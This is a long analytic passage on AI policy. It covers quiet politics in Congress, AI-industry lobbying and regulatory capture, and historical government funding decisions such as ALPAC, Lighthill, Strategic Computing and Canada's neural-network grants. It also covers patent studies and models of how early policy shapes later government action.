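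Of the bills that were popular and did not divide Democratic voters from Republican ones, 44% failed, which gives Bazelon and Yglesias some support. Congress does not simply pass whatever the public finds uncontroversial. We don't know whether those bills would have done better with less public attention, because the researchers chose all 103 issues for their prominence. The Secret Congress thesis remains a plausible guess with a good mechanism behind it.

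Bazelon and Yglesias's account is compatible with Culpepper's account of quiet politics, because they explain whether a bill passes while he explains who decides what is in it. Congress could quietly pass a bipartisan bill that gives an industry everything it asked for.

### The National AI Initiative Act

Congress passed a law about AI while AI research was getting little attention. In May 2019 a group of senators led by the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republican Rob Portman introduced a bill for a national AI research strategy. In March 2020 Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Democrat who chaired the House science committee, and Frank Lucas, its senior Republican, introduced the National AI Initiative Act. Neither bill became law by itself, but Congress put a version of the House text into the defence authorization bill, which is thousands of pages long and passes every year.

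Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI. He objected to provisions on renaming military bases and wanted Congress to repeal a law that protects websites from lawsuits. The House overrode him by 322 votes to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13, and the bill became law on 1 January 2021. Most Americans who followed the dispute could have missed that the bill contained an AI policy.

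The Act created a White House office to coordinate federal work on AI and a committee of outside advisers. It directed the National Science Foundation to support a network of AI research institutes and told the federal standards agency, NIST, to write a voluntary framework for managing AI's risks. It also ordered a task force to plan shared computing facilities for academics. Congress authorised agencies to spend several billion dollars over five years, but had to provide the money in separate bills. The Act required nothing of private AI developers.

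Some of this would have happened without the Act. Trump had already launched an American AI Initiative by executive order in February 2019, and the National Science Foundation announced its first AI institutes in August 2020. The Act mainly gave these efforts a firmer legal basis. The instruction to NIST and the shared computing plan are more likely to have been Congress's own additions.

The Act looks like a typical product of Secret Congress, because senior members of both parties wrote it, the president did not campaign for it, and very few voters were paying attention. But both parties like research funding anyway, so the Act might have passed even with more public attention. It is harder to say whether the Act is a case of quiet politics, because companies could have benefited from it without shaping it. They had good reason to welcome public money for research and a risk framework they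 could ignore, but so did universities.

In April 2019 three Democrats introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have made large companies check their automated decision systems for bias and other problems. It got no more public attention than the research bills, and neither chamber voted on it. Culpepper's account would explain this by the companies' interests, since they had reason to dislike the bill, and Bazelon and Yglesias's by the lack of a Republican sponsor. Both explanations fit the case, so it doesn't show which is right.

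It does show that the sceptic's first premise was false by 2020. Most of the public ignored AI, but a few legislators and their staff were writing policy with it in mind. They had more success funding AI than regulating it.

### What happened when people noticed

A later bill is a better test of the two accounts. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Kellogg cites the clause as an example of policy buried in a larger bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the clause was there. State officials of both parties and child-safety groups then objected in public, and on 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

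This is close to what Culpepper would predict, since a clause that leading AI companies welcomed survived while it was obscure and failed once people noticed it. It fits the Secret Congress theory badly, because attention brought the parties together. But senators were voting to leave the law as it was, which is much easier than agreeing on a new one. The administration kept trying to block state AI laws, and Trump later signed an executive order against them.

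Stopping the clause did not take mass attention. Even a year later, hardly any Americans named AI in answer to pollsters' open-ended questions. Culpepper writes that voters influence governments only when governments think voters are paying attention. In this case, it was apparently enough that senators thought voters might start paying attention.

AI companies have meanwhile spent more on influencing Washington. OpenAI's federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and by 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were each spending about $3 million a year. Meta, which lobbies on much besides AI, spent about $24 million in 2024. These are small sums for such companies. OpenAI's 2024 lobbying spending was less than 0.05% of the roughly $5 billion it spent on research compute that year. Such low spending makes more sense if officials listen to these companies because of their expertise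 and large investments than if influence depends mainly on lobbying budgets.

Election spending is larger and much easier to see. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) mentions a campaign in which backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. The campaign used a super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Elon Musk gave $250 million to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election, though he had many interests besides his AI company. By the 2026 midterms, the industry's spending had reached about $150 million.

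The companies were divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. Culpepper says this kind of split weakens business. After the election, Transformer judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and those that favoured safety rules had done well. One election is weak evidence, particularly since Democrats won it easily for reasons mostly unrelated to AI. But companies would have had little reason to spend so much in public if they could still settle everything in private meetings.

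### Mapping corporate influence on AI rules

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry comes to steer the officials who are supposed to oversee it. Birhane and colleagues made the broadest attempt so far to list the ways AI companies influence their regulators. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation. They combined their notes with earlier research, including work on the tobacco, oil and drug industries, and identified 27 mechanisms in five categories. These include lobbying, private meetings, funding academic research and exaggerating what a product can do. Another is the "revolving door" between government and industry. Cédric O, for example, was France's minister for digital affairs before becoming an adviser and shareholder at the AI company Mistral.

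The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Of these, 25 came from the experts' own collection, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU AI Act, between late 2023 and early 2025. Two researchers labelled each article separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed. They recorded 249 instances, with at least one in all but 11 articles. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles.

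The two labellers often disagreed before they discussed their choices. They had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some but not all of the same mechanisms for another 44, and none of the same for 35. Another pair might have reached different totals. The definitions are also very broad. Breaking an existing law counts as capture, although infringing copyright does not in itself influence the people who write copyright law. A government's adoption of industry's arguments also counts, even if officials sincerely believe them.

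The reliance on news articles is a bigger problem if the aim is to test quiet politics. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of those from Reuters. The experts had collected articles about corporate influence, so the Reuters figure better reflects ordinary reporting. But reporters never hear about most private meetings, so even that figure is a poor measure of how much lobbying goes on. The method therefore works least well for quiet politics, where Culpepper expects business to have the most influence.

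Birhane and colleagues don't claim to show that any of these tactics changed a law. They found about two mechanisms per article in the first two periods and about three in early 2025, but companies may try harder because they are starting to lose. The list is useful for knowing what to look for, but not for judging how often the tactics work.

### What someone outside the industry should expect

Suppose an academic wants Congress to fund more AI safety research. Bazelon and Yglesias would advise finding a few interested members in each party, briefing their staff, helping to draft the text and avoiding hashtag campaigns. The academic should also accept that legislators will change the proposal. They added hostile language about China to the Senate's 2021 science bill, which was partly why Republicans could vote for it. Companies have little reason to fight a research grant. The National AI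 Initiative Act suggests that this approach can work.

Now suppose the same academic wants the government to test every powerful model before its release, and the companies object. The companies would have the greatest advantage in a quiet negotiation. On Culpepper's account, the academic would need press coverage that makes officials worry about voters, technical knowledge that officials trust as much as the companies', or a large company that breaks with the others. Research on the EU gives some hope that press coverage would help. Stevens, in *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting*, found that citizen groups were more likely than business to influence which issues the EU takes up, and that their lead was clearest when they attracted media attention. But a group that gets an issue onto the agenda is still far from getting the rule it wants.

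In the United States, publicity also risks making AI a partisan issue. Among the 103 prominent issues, those that divided Democratic and Republican voters more sharply were more likely to pass the House and then fail in the Senate. AI had not clearly divided voters along party lines by 2026, when half of Americans agreed with neither party about it, but that could change quickly.

Deadlock in Congress would benefit AI developers that oppose binding rules, because US law mostly permits what developers do by default. Stopping a favour to the industry, such as the 2025 clause, may take only enough public pressure to make legislators nervous, but supporters of a binding rule also need to keep either party from adopting the rule as its own.

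## Have government funding decisions changed the course of AI research?

Legislators have found it easier to agree on paying for AI research than on regulating it, and for several decades the field depended on government money. From the early 1960s, most American AI research relied on grants from the National Science Foundation and the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), the Defense Department's agency for speculative technology. British researchers relied on the Science Research Council. Few voters knew the work existed, so a few officials could expand or end a line of research without public debate.

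Government funding decisions are good evidence on whether policy can affect AI development when the public and governments pay AI research little attention. But officials usually cut a field's funding after it has disappointed them, and a disappointing field might have shrunk anyway.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation began paying for machine translation in the 1950s, mainly because they wanted to read Russian science. In 1963 they asked for outside advice, and the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it.

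The committee first asked whether the government needed translating machines at all, according to *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996). It found that one federal service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. It also found that scientists could learn to read Russian papers in their own field in 200 hours or less. When researchers at Georgetown University tried to produce useful translations by machine, people had to correct the output, and the result cost more and took slightly longer than ordinary translation. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

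It also put government spending on the subject at about $20 million over ten years, a figure that writers have repeated ever since. Hutchins found in the committee's own appendix that this total included almost $1.4 million for linguistics research with little connection to translation. The total also included nearly $12 million from the armed forces with no list of recipients, and much of that probably paid for computer equipment. He thinks the true figure was nearer $12–13 million.

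After the report came out in 1966, American agencies stopped most of their funding, and substantial support did not return for about twenty years. Researchers learned to keep quiet about their interest in the subject. Nelson (1967), reporting for the magazine Science, found only a few American institutions still working on it.

The committee was only partly responsible for this. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown had received no funding after 1963. Other groups carried on after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. The Texas group started again in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens. So the agencies were already losing patience before the report, which turned a decline into a near collapse.

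Most people also forgot half of the report's advice. According to a letter printed at the front of the report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966), some people feared the report would end support for all research on computers and language. Pierce therefore proposed spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, the scientific study of language with computers, at four or five centres. That is more than the government had been spending a year on machine translation, even by the committee's own high estimate. If officials had followed the advice in full, they would have increased the funding and moved it to more basic research.

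In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a paper about translation. These models need quantities of text and computing power that nobody had in 1970, so ALPAC probably didn't delay them by decades. Hutchins describes a smaller and more plausible loss, with American researchers falling behind in work on languages other than English while Europeans and the Japanese kept going. In *Machine Translation*, he dates the field's revival to the 1980s. ALPAC changed where research happened and what direction it took, but there is much less reason to think it changed when good machine translation arrived.

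Three years after the ALPAC report, Congress changed AI funding through a law that was not about AI. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969, passed during the Vietnam War, barred the Defense Department from funding research without a clear link to a military function. Congress softened the wording a year later, but ARPA's managers had become more cautious. In the 1970s they wanted specific results from AI laboratories that were used to spending grants more or less as they liked. The amendment affected AI research because so much of the field's money came from one agency.

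### The Lighthill report

By the late 1960s Edinburgh was a centre of British AI, helped by a large Science Research Council grant. According to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), the psychologist Richard Gregory handled much of the administration until he left in 1970. His colleagues then quarrelled over who should take over that work and who could use the computers, and the university considered moving one research group out of the department. Meanwhile, researchers at Edinburgh and Sussex were both asking for expensive American machines.

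The council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician famous for his work on fluids, to survey the field. John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who had given AI its name, was not a neutral reviewer. He wrote in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that the council wanted help deciding which funding requests to grant, and that Lighthill said he had no previous acquaintance with the subject.

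Lighthill doubted that AI was a coherent field, and he divided it into three categories. He thought category A, advanced automation, and category C, the use of computers to study the brain, had both produced useful work. Category B was the "bridge" between them, mostly the attempt to build intelligent robots, and he thought it had achieved very little. He was also disappointed by programs that proved mathematical theorems. As a problem gets bigger, the number of possibilities a program has to search can grow so quickly that a faster computer hardly helps. Lighthill called this growth the combinatorial explosion.

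Bushell calls the impact of Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973) "seismic" and writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, though he gives no figure. According to an overview published with an online copy of the report, confidence in the field stayed low for almost a decade, but research continued.

Historians have since become less willing to treat Lighthill as the cause. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's private papers to show that the council had steered him before he began his supposedly independent report. Agar also traces the criticisms to Lighthill's lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. On this account, the council was already worried about the cost of AI and picked a reviewer who was likely to share its doubts. Some researchers shared these doubts too. Christopher Longuet-Higgins,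 one of the most distinguished scientists in the Edinburgh department, sided with Lighthill because he valued AI as a way of understanding the mind and saw little point in it otherwise.

The council would therefore probably have refused the American computers in any case, but it might not have given up on so much basic research if its reviewer had used a gentler standard. McCarthy later recalled telling Lighthill in a public debate that scientists had studied turbulence for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Lighthill, who studied turbulence himself, replied that it was time to give up on it.

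Lighthill charged £491.40 for 39 days' work. Even if his report accounts for only part of the cut, it helped change Britain's AI research for very little money. One research council could also make the cut without a vote in Parliament.

The government changed its mind a decade later. In October 1982 Roger Needham, who had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973, and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a substantial increase in staff and equipment at Edinburgh. Officials had become worried about Japan by the following year, when Britain started the Alvey programme, which put about £350 million of public and company money into advanced computing.

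### Japan's Fifth Generation and America's Strategic Computing

Japan's trade ministry began its Fifth Generation project in 1982. Over ten years the ministry spent roughly $400 million on a new kind of computer meant to reason by logical inference, converse with people and translate between languages. Engineers on loan from big electronics companies designed machines with many processors working in parallel, along with software based on formal logic.

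The project produced working prototypes, but hardly anyone wanted them. By 1992 ordinary workstations were so fast and cheap that there was little reason to buy a special machine for logical reasoning, and the ministry gave the software away. The project trained a generation of Japanese computer scientists, but it also committed them to an approach that turned out to be wrong. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked for Japan's public broadcaster, had published a neural network that anticipated today's image-recognition networks, but the national plan made little use of such ideas.

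The project probably had more effect abroad, where it frightened governments into spending. Besides prompting Alvey, it helped DARPA win support in Congress for the Strategic Computing programme, which began in 1983. In the standard history of the programme, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman (2002) put the extra spending at $1 billion over ten years. DARPA funded chips, parallel computers and AI software together, and promised the armed forces a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles.

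DARPA got none of them in the form it had promised. On an early public run in 1985, the vehicle covered about a kilometre at walking pace. In 1987 Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing research office. He thought much of AI was little more than clever programming, and he cut AI funding sharply. The cuts contributed to the slump in AI at the end of the decade, though the companies that made special computers for AI were in trouble for the same reason as the Japanese project. Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing never achieved machine intelligence but produced real advances in computing.

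Some of the benefits also came too late for the programme to get credit for them. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University had worked on self-driving vehicles under Strategic Computing, and they continued after the Army lost interest. In 2004 DARPA offered a prize for a driverless race across the desert, and no vehicle got further than about seven miles. A year later five finished, with Stanford's first and two from Carnegie Mellon close behind. Google built its driverless car team around people from both universities. Brundage and Bryson credit the competition with helping to bring about large-scale corporate investment. The first prize in 2005 was $2 million, a tiny part of what Strategic Computing had cost, but the winners could draw on twenty years of previously funded research.

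Both national programmes show that governments could change the amount and kind of AI research people did. Neither produced the technology its planners wanted, and both lost out to general-purpose computers that companies were improving for other customers.

### Canada's small grants to neural-network research

Neural networks are programs loosely inspired by the brain, which learn by adjusting the strength of many connections. Their popularity rose and fell from the 1950s onwards, and by the early 2000s most AI researchers had lost interest in them. Canada was one of the few places that kept funding research on them.

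Geoffrey Hinton, a British researcher who disliked taking military money, moved from Carnegie Mellon to Toronto in 1987. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a charity that gets much of its income from governments, paid for part of his time so that he could teach less. In 2004 it agreed to fund a neural network programme led by Hinton, for a few hundred thousand dollars a year. Through the programme, he met regularly with Yoshua Bengio, who worked in Montreal, and Yann LeCun, who worked in New York. Ordinary government research grants paid for many of their students.

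In 2012 Hinton and two of those students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in a contest to identify the objects in photographs. The network got about 15% of the answers wrong, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Technology companies rushed to hire people who understood the method. Google bought the three researchers' company within months, and Sutskever later helped found OpenAI.

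The Canadian grants seem to have achieved more for their size than any other public funding in the history of AI, but there are reasons not to give them too much credit. LeCun had done important work at the telephone company AT&T, and a Swiss group was winning image-recognition contests with neural networks by 2011. The Toronto entry also depended on a huge collection of labelled photographs and on chips that Nvidia had designed for video games. Someone else would probably have had a similar success within a few years. We also remember the Canadian grants because they worked, and governments have made many other small grants to unfashionable ideas that turned out to have little merit.

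The grants had a clearer effect on where the research took place. Toronto and Montreal became leading centres of AI, and in 2017 Canada adopted a national AI strategy with C$125 million to maintain their position. It is less clear whether the country gained much commercially. Balsillie Papers' *Canada's Deteriorating AI Position* warns that Canada could quickly fall behind as companies elsewhere take ownership of AI inventions.

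### What public research money usually does

Five cases are too few to show how much public funding matters, especially when historians disagree about each of them. Economists have better evidence from other fields, where funding rules sometimes create something close to an experiment.

Sabrina Howell (2017) studied US Department of Energy grants to small companies. Officials ranked the applicants and funded those above a cut-off, so companies just above and just below it were similar apart from the grant. An early grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later getting venture capital, and the winners filed more patents. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) studied the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Because of quirks in how it chooses between projects, some areas received more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. An extra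 $10 million led to between two and three more patents by private companies.

Enrico Moretti and colleagues studied defence research in rich countries and found that when governments increased their research spending in an industry by 10%, companies in that industry increased theirs by 5–6%. Public money could achieve little if companies instead responded to it by spending less of their own.

The design of a programme matters as well. Howell and other colleagues (2025) found no clear benefit to small companies from winning US Air Force grants for technologies the Air Force had specified, but companies that won grants for their own ideas attracted more investment and produced better patents. Baquié, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Shaping Innovation* that industrial policies around the world do not, on average, raise a country's own patent applications over four years. The exceptions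 include policies for young industries, and AI was arguably a young industry for most of its history.

There is good evidence that research grants can produce inventions, but much weaker evidence that a government can pick an industry and make it inventive. National AI strategies include both kinds of policy.

### Do national AI policies slow inventors down?

Some enthusiasts for technological progress joke that the best way to slow AI down is to start a federal AI programme and spend billions on it. J. Storrs Hall, an engineer, makes a similar argument in earnest about molecular nanotechnology. He argues that federal money ruined research on it in the United States because established scientists took over the field to get the grants. Critics of Hall point out that this would not explain why the research also faded in other countries, or why other fields with generous public funding have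 thrived. For AI, the worry would be that grants draw people into writing proposals and unimportant papers.

The latest version of *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, by Leo Liu, Fariborz Moshirian, Vikram Nanda and Sheng Xu, examines about 1.57 million AI patent filings from 2006 to 2019 by inventors in 42 countries. The researchers took a list of national policies from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and used a language model to pick out those that support AI. They counted a country as having an AI policy from the year of its first one.

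The study used a difference-in-differences design. It compared changes among inventors in countries that had adopted an AI policy with changes among inventors in countries that had not yet done so or never did. The model compares each inventor with their own earlier record, so it allows for lasting differences in ability. It also allows for worldwide changes from year to year.

After a country's first national policy, its inventors filed about 9% fewer AI patents than the comparison group would suggest. When Liu and colleagues weighted patents by later citations, the fall was 37.5%. Both declines are relative to the comparison group, so output could still have risen. For example, if inventors in one country went from 100 patents to 120 after a policy, while similar inventors elsewhere went from 100 to 132, that would count as a 9% fall.

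The patents also became more unusual. Liu and colleagues call a patent novel if no highly similar one appeared in the same year. The share of novel patents rose by 2.8 percentage points, or about 11% of its average level, and the number of them rose slightly. Novel patents are about 30% more likely than others to receive no citations, but also more likely to be among the most cited. Liu and colleagues conclude that the policies are doing what governments intended. Inventors take on riskier projects, most of which fail, and output dips before it recovers. By the eighth year, inventors were producing more patents in the most-cited 1% than expected from the comparison group, but still fewer patents overall.

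This is a reasonable story, but its emphasis has changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version, Liu, Moshirian and colleagues' *Innovation Policy and Inventors’ Productivity*, led with the fall in productivity and suggested that governments were making it worse by funding the wrong projects. The newer one leads with the rise in novelty. Both show the same main pattern, so the change of emphasis is a matter of interpretation.

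Liu and colleagues test some of the other possible explanations. Patent trends in the two groups were similar before the policies, which suggests that governments didn't adopt them because their inventors were already falling behind. A general slowdown in a country's inventiveness should have reduced other patents too, but the effect on those was much smaller and could have been chance. Military AI patents didn't fall, as they should have if inventors had begun keeping AI secret for security reasons. The result also holds without China, whose enormous growth in patents could have made every country that adopted a policy earlier look worse by comparison.

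Other problems are harder to dismiss.

- Countries that were already losing AI inventors were more likely to adopt a policy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that they cannot blame the policies for the fall in the number of inventors. It also makes the similar patent trends less reassuring.
- The effect is too big for the policies. The United States counts as having an AI policy from 2011, when it began a robotics programme with about $70 million. Large companies file most American AI patents, and few of their inventors can have noticed. It is hard to see how such a programme could have cut the citation-weighted output of the average AI inventor by more than a third.
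- The recovery rests on very few countries. The patents end in 2019, so only countries that adopted a policy in 2011 have an eighth year of results. One of them is the United States, where neural networks were taking off for other reasons.
- Patents are a poor measure of AI research. Academics mostly publish papers instead, so a policy that moved people from companies to universities could reduce patents without reducing research.
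- The data need checking. The latest version gives the number of policies as 120 in one place and 188 in another. The two versions also describe different methods of finding AI patents outside the United States, yet both report exactly 1,568,818 filings.

Grants and shared infrastructure were associated with fewer but more novel patents, while ethical guidelines and regulation were associated with fewer and less novel ones. The second pattern was most common in Europe, so something else about European countries may explain it.

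The study is therefore weak support for the joke. At most, it suggests that a national strategy is unlikely to increase AI patents quickly. The experiments with grants in other fields are better evidence, and they suggest that public money usually speeds up research.

### How much public money is left?

Government's share of AI research funding has changed more than anything else in this history. American civilian agencies spent about $1.8 billion on AI research in fiscal year 2023, according to Stanford's AI Index. The Pentagon requested another $1.8 billion for AI in 2025, though not all of that was for research. The federal government probably spent no more than about $5 billion on AI research in 2025, even allowing generously for growth and for programmes that officials label differently.

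OpenAI alone spent about that much on research compute in 2024, and Anthropic spent not much less in 2025. Alphabet and Meta together spent more than $90 billion on research and development of all kinds in 2024, and a large part of it must have gone to AI. Public money therefore probably funds well under a tenth of American AI research. The industry's capital spending, close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, isn't a fair comparison with public research budgets because most of it pays for buildings and chips that serve customers.

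Other governments have announced large sums. For policies that began by 2019, Liu and colleagues put average yearly AI budgets at about $6 billion in Saudi Arabia, $4.2 billion in the United Kingdom, $2.6 billion in China and $1.7 billion in the United States. Britain probably wasn't spending more than twice as much as the United States on AI research, so governments must be counting different things.

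A simple formula shows why the share matters:

**change in total spending = public share × proportional cut in public money × part of the cut that private money does not replace**

The numbers in this table are illustrative. In both cases the government halves its budget and private funders make up a quarter of the loss.

| | Public share | Cut | Part not replaced | Fall in total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
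| Government pays for most research | 80% | 50% | 75% | 30% |
| Companies pay for nearly all research | 2% | 50% | 75% | 0.75% |

The first case roughly describes the period of the ALPAC and Lighthill reports, when a committee could seriously damage a field. In the second, the effect of the same decision would be hard to detect. A government would also struggle to speed AI up. With a 2% share of total spending, it would have to multiply its budget by six to raise the total by 10%, even if companies did not cut back in response. A government could decide to spend on that scale later, as some did in the space race, but none has done so for AI research.

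The last term can also exceed 100%. If companies spend more when governments do, as Moretti and colleagues found in defence, a cut in public funding also reduces private spending. If companies withdrew 50 cents for every public dollar lost, the fall in the second case would be 1.5%, which is still small.

The formula's main weakness is that it treats every dollar as equal. Public money pays for much of the training of the researchers whom companies later hire. If a government stopped supporting doctoral students, total spending on AI would barely change for years, but companies would eventually find it harder to recruit. Companies could pay for the training themselves, but each has a reason to let its rivals do it.

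Public funders can also sustain research that nobody expects to make money from, as Canada did with neural networks. This argument is now harder to make for the most expensive research. Liu and colleagues say that AI needs government support because it is so rooted in basic science, but the two papers they mention as leading to ChatGPT came from OpenAI and Google. Companies now do basic AI research when they can see a use for it, so public money is left for ideas they can't see a use for and for work that would mainly benefit others.

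Safety research is partly of that second kind. The formula also applies to individual parts of AI, and the public share of a small subject can be much higher than 2%. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute started a fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control, with an initial £15 million. That is too little to change how quickly companies build more powerful models, but it could pay for a noticeable part of the academic work on controlling them.

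## Can policy made early shape what governments decide later?

Governments now pay for only a small part of AI research, so changing their grants has little effect on the field. The main reply to the sceptic is that governments will one day intervene on a large scale, by spending far more, taking over laboratories or forbidding some kinds of work, and that policy made beforehand will shape how they do it.

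If this reply is right, an early policy can matter even if it doesn't change AI research when it passes and voters don't notice it. But governments have to act before it is too late, and the early policy must still have some influence when they do.

### Better relations between countries

In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering in the far future, argued that governments had a decent chance of being the first to build AGI. He did not expect the armed forces of a powerful country to leave such a technology in private hands. Unless the US military was already ahead in secret, he thought it would at some point confiscate the work from Google or Facebook. He allowed that this might not happen if AI improved too suddenly for anyone to react, or if developers stayed hidden or moved to a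 country that protected them.

If governments do end up in control, their relations with one another will matter a lot. A country that fears losing a race has a reason to skimp on safety, and a hostile one is more likely to want AI as a weapon. Tomasik therefore thought that donors worried about AI should consider funding work on international cooperation. He suggested research on arms races, better ways to check that countries keep to treaties, and stronger international institutions, along with trade and democracy, which have historically made war less likely. Most of these policies aren't specific to AI. Tomasik still suspected that technical research on AI safety was a better use of money, and he recommended cooperation mainly to people who didn't want to fund that research.

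Tomasik also reported some contrary evidence. In 1986 Ted Greenwood, who studied nuclear arms control, concluded that no agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and could build. Greenwood thought one treaty might have held back a Soviet programme. McGinnis argued that a global agreement on AI weapons would fail for the same reasons as nuclear disarmament, partly because nobody could verify it. Tomasik offered the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers as counterexamples, but they are mixed evidence because the Soviet Union secretly broke the biological weapons ban for years.

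By late 2026 no government had confiscated a leading AI laboratory, but American security agencies had become more involved with them. President Trump's order of June 2026 set up secret tests of how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Developers who take part let the government use those models for up to 30 days before anyone else.

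Several of President Biden's international efforts on AI seem to have fizzled or lost priority under Trump, according to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025). Biden and President Xi of China had agreed to limit AI's role in decisions about nuclear weapons, and had sent senior officials to Geneva for talks.

### Institutions before rules

In the late 2010s, some other people who worried about advanced AI argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that governments should build sound institutions of their own before writing rules about AI. Nobody could predict what advanced AI would look like, so a detailed rule would probably not suit it. But a government could still influence who would make the later decisions, what they would know and what they would have to consider.

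British policy offers some models for AI policy. The Climate Change Act sets targets for cutting emissions and lets later governments choose the methods. The Office for Nuclear Regulation employs inspectors who often have long experience in the industry. It gets 97% of its money from fees on nuclear sites and lets each site decide how to meet its safety goals. An AI regulator based on these models could change its requirements as the technology changed, without waiting for a new law.

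The argument was timely because countries from China to Tunisia were already writing national AI strategies. Few officials were thinking about AI that could transform society. Specific rules for such AI could wait, but the strategies and advisory bodies would be in place when officials started to think about it.

This approach has risks. A capable institution is useful to whoever controls it, and a government that understands AI better may build more dangerous systems or try to get ahead of other countries. The founders may also pick the wrong design. And if governments would have adopted good practice anyway, the campaign for it achieves nothing. Tomasik's proposals help only with rivalry between states and good domestic institutions only with incompetence, so a government could sensibly pursue both.

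### Why early choices might last

Both arguments rely on *path dependence*, the tendency of early choices to make some later choices easier and others harder. A new agency hires people who want it to continue. Companies that have spent money obeying a rule don't want newer rivals to escape it. Lawyers copy definitions from one law into the next. After a few years, changing course is harder, even if another choice would have been just as good at the start.

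Stix and Maas (2021) argued in *Bridging the Gap* that AI policy was still new enough for people to choose how to describe its problems and which tools to use on them. They expected it to become more rigid soon, as public perceptions and commercial interests settled, and they worried that talk of an AI "arms race" would persist.

The political scientist John Kingdon described a related idea, the *policy window*, in 1984. A window opens when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, and it may soon close. When something like a scandal suddenly forces officials to act, they tend to use a proposal that already exists, because a workable bill can take years to write. This is a good reason to work on proposals even when there is little political interest in them.

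The difficulty with early policy is knowing what to propose. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. A government can change a technology's course most easily early on, when it can't yet tell which changes will be needed. By the time the harm is obvious, companies, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 2005, for example, a government could have set strict rules for a few small social media companies, but hardly anyone knew what the rules should prevent.

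Path dependence makes Collingridge's dilemma worse, because early mistakes can last as long as early successes. Collingridge sensibly advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, but a policy that is easy to correct is often also easy for its opponents to scrap.

### A simple model

The future-decisions argument is easier to judge as a formula:

**expected effect = chance that governments act in time × chance that the early policy still has influence × effect it then has**

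"In time" means while a government can still change how the most important AI systems turn out. The second chance assumes that governments act in time. The effect is how much better their decision is than it would have been without the early policy. It is zero if they would have made the same decision anyway, and negative if the early policy makes the decision worse.

A campaigner who wants to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe can press now for a detailed rule, press now for a capable agency, or wait until people understand the technology better. The numbers in this table are illustrative. For someone who waits, the second number is the chance of getting a new policy passed when it is needed.

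| Choice | Chance governments act in time | Chance the policy has influence then | Reduction in risk if it does | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rule now | 60% | 10% | 10 points | 0.6 points |
| Capable agency now | 60% | 30% | 6 points | 1.08 points |
| Better rule later | 60% | 10% | 15 points | 0.9 points |

The agency scores highest here because it is three times as likely to have influence as the early rule and more than half as useful. But if a later rule's chance of passing were slightly higher, at 15%, waiting would be worth 1.35 points, more than either of the other options.

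The chance that governments act in time is the same in each row of the table, so it doesn't affect the ranking. It does affect whether any of the three options is worth the effort, and a sceptic who puts it near zero should give up on all of them. In practice, an agency might raise that chance by warning ministers early, an effect not included in the table. The options can also be combined, because an agency founded now could help write the better rule later.

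### How governments handled other dangers

History gives some idea of how likely governments are to act in time. For MIRI's 2013 review, Sinick looked for past dangers that resembled AGI in six ways. AGI might become a threat at an unpredictable time, when the world had little experience of it. A good outcome might require global coordination and a lot of careful preparation. A bad outcome would be a disaster for the whole world, so policy-makers would have strong personal reasons to prevent it.

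The 2008 financial crisis was the closest match among the cases Sinick examined. It hurt a wide range of people, including many in power, yet those in power failed to foresee it or coordinate. Senior officials ignored warnings about how much banks had borrowed, and no agency was responsible for some of the risks. Sinick called this a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would deal with AI successfully. He based this assessment mostly on one book by a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve.

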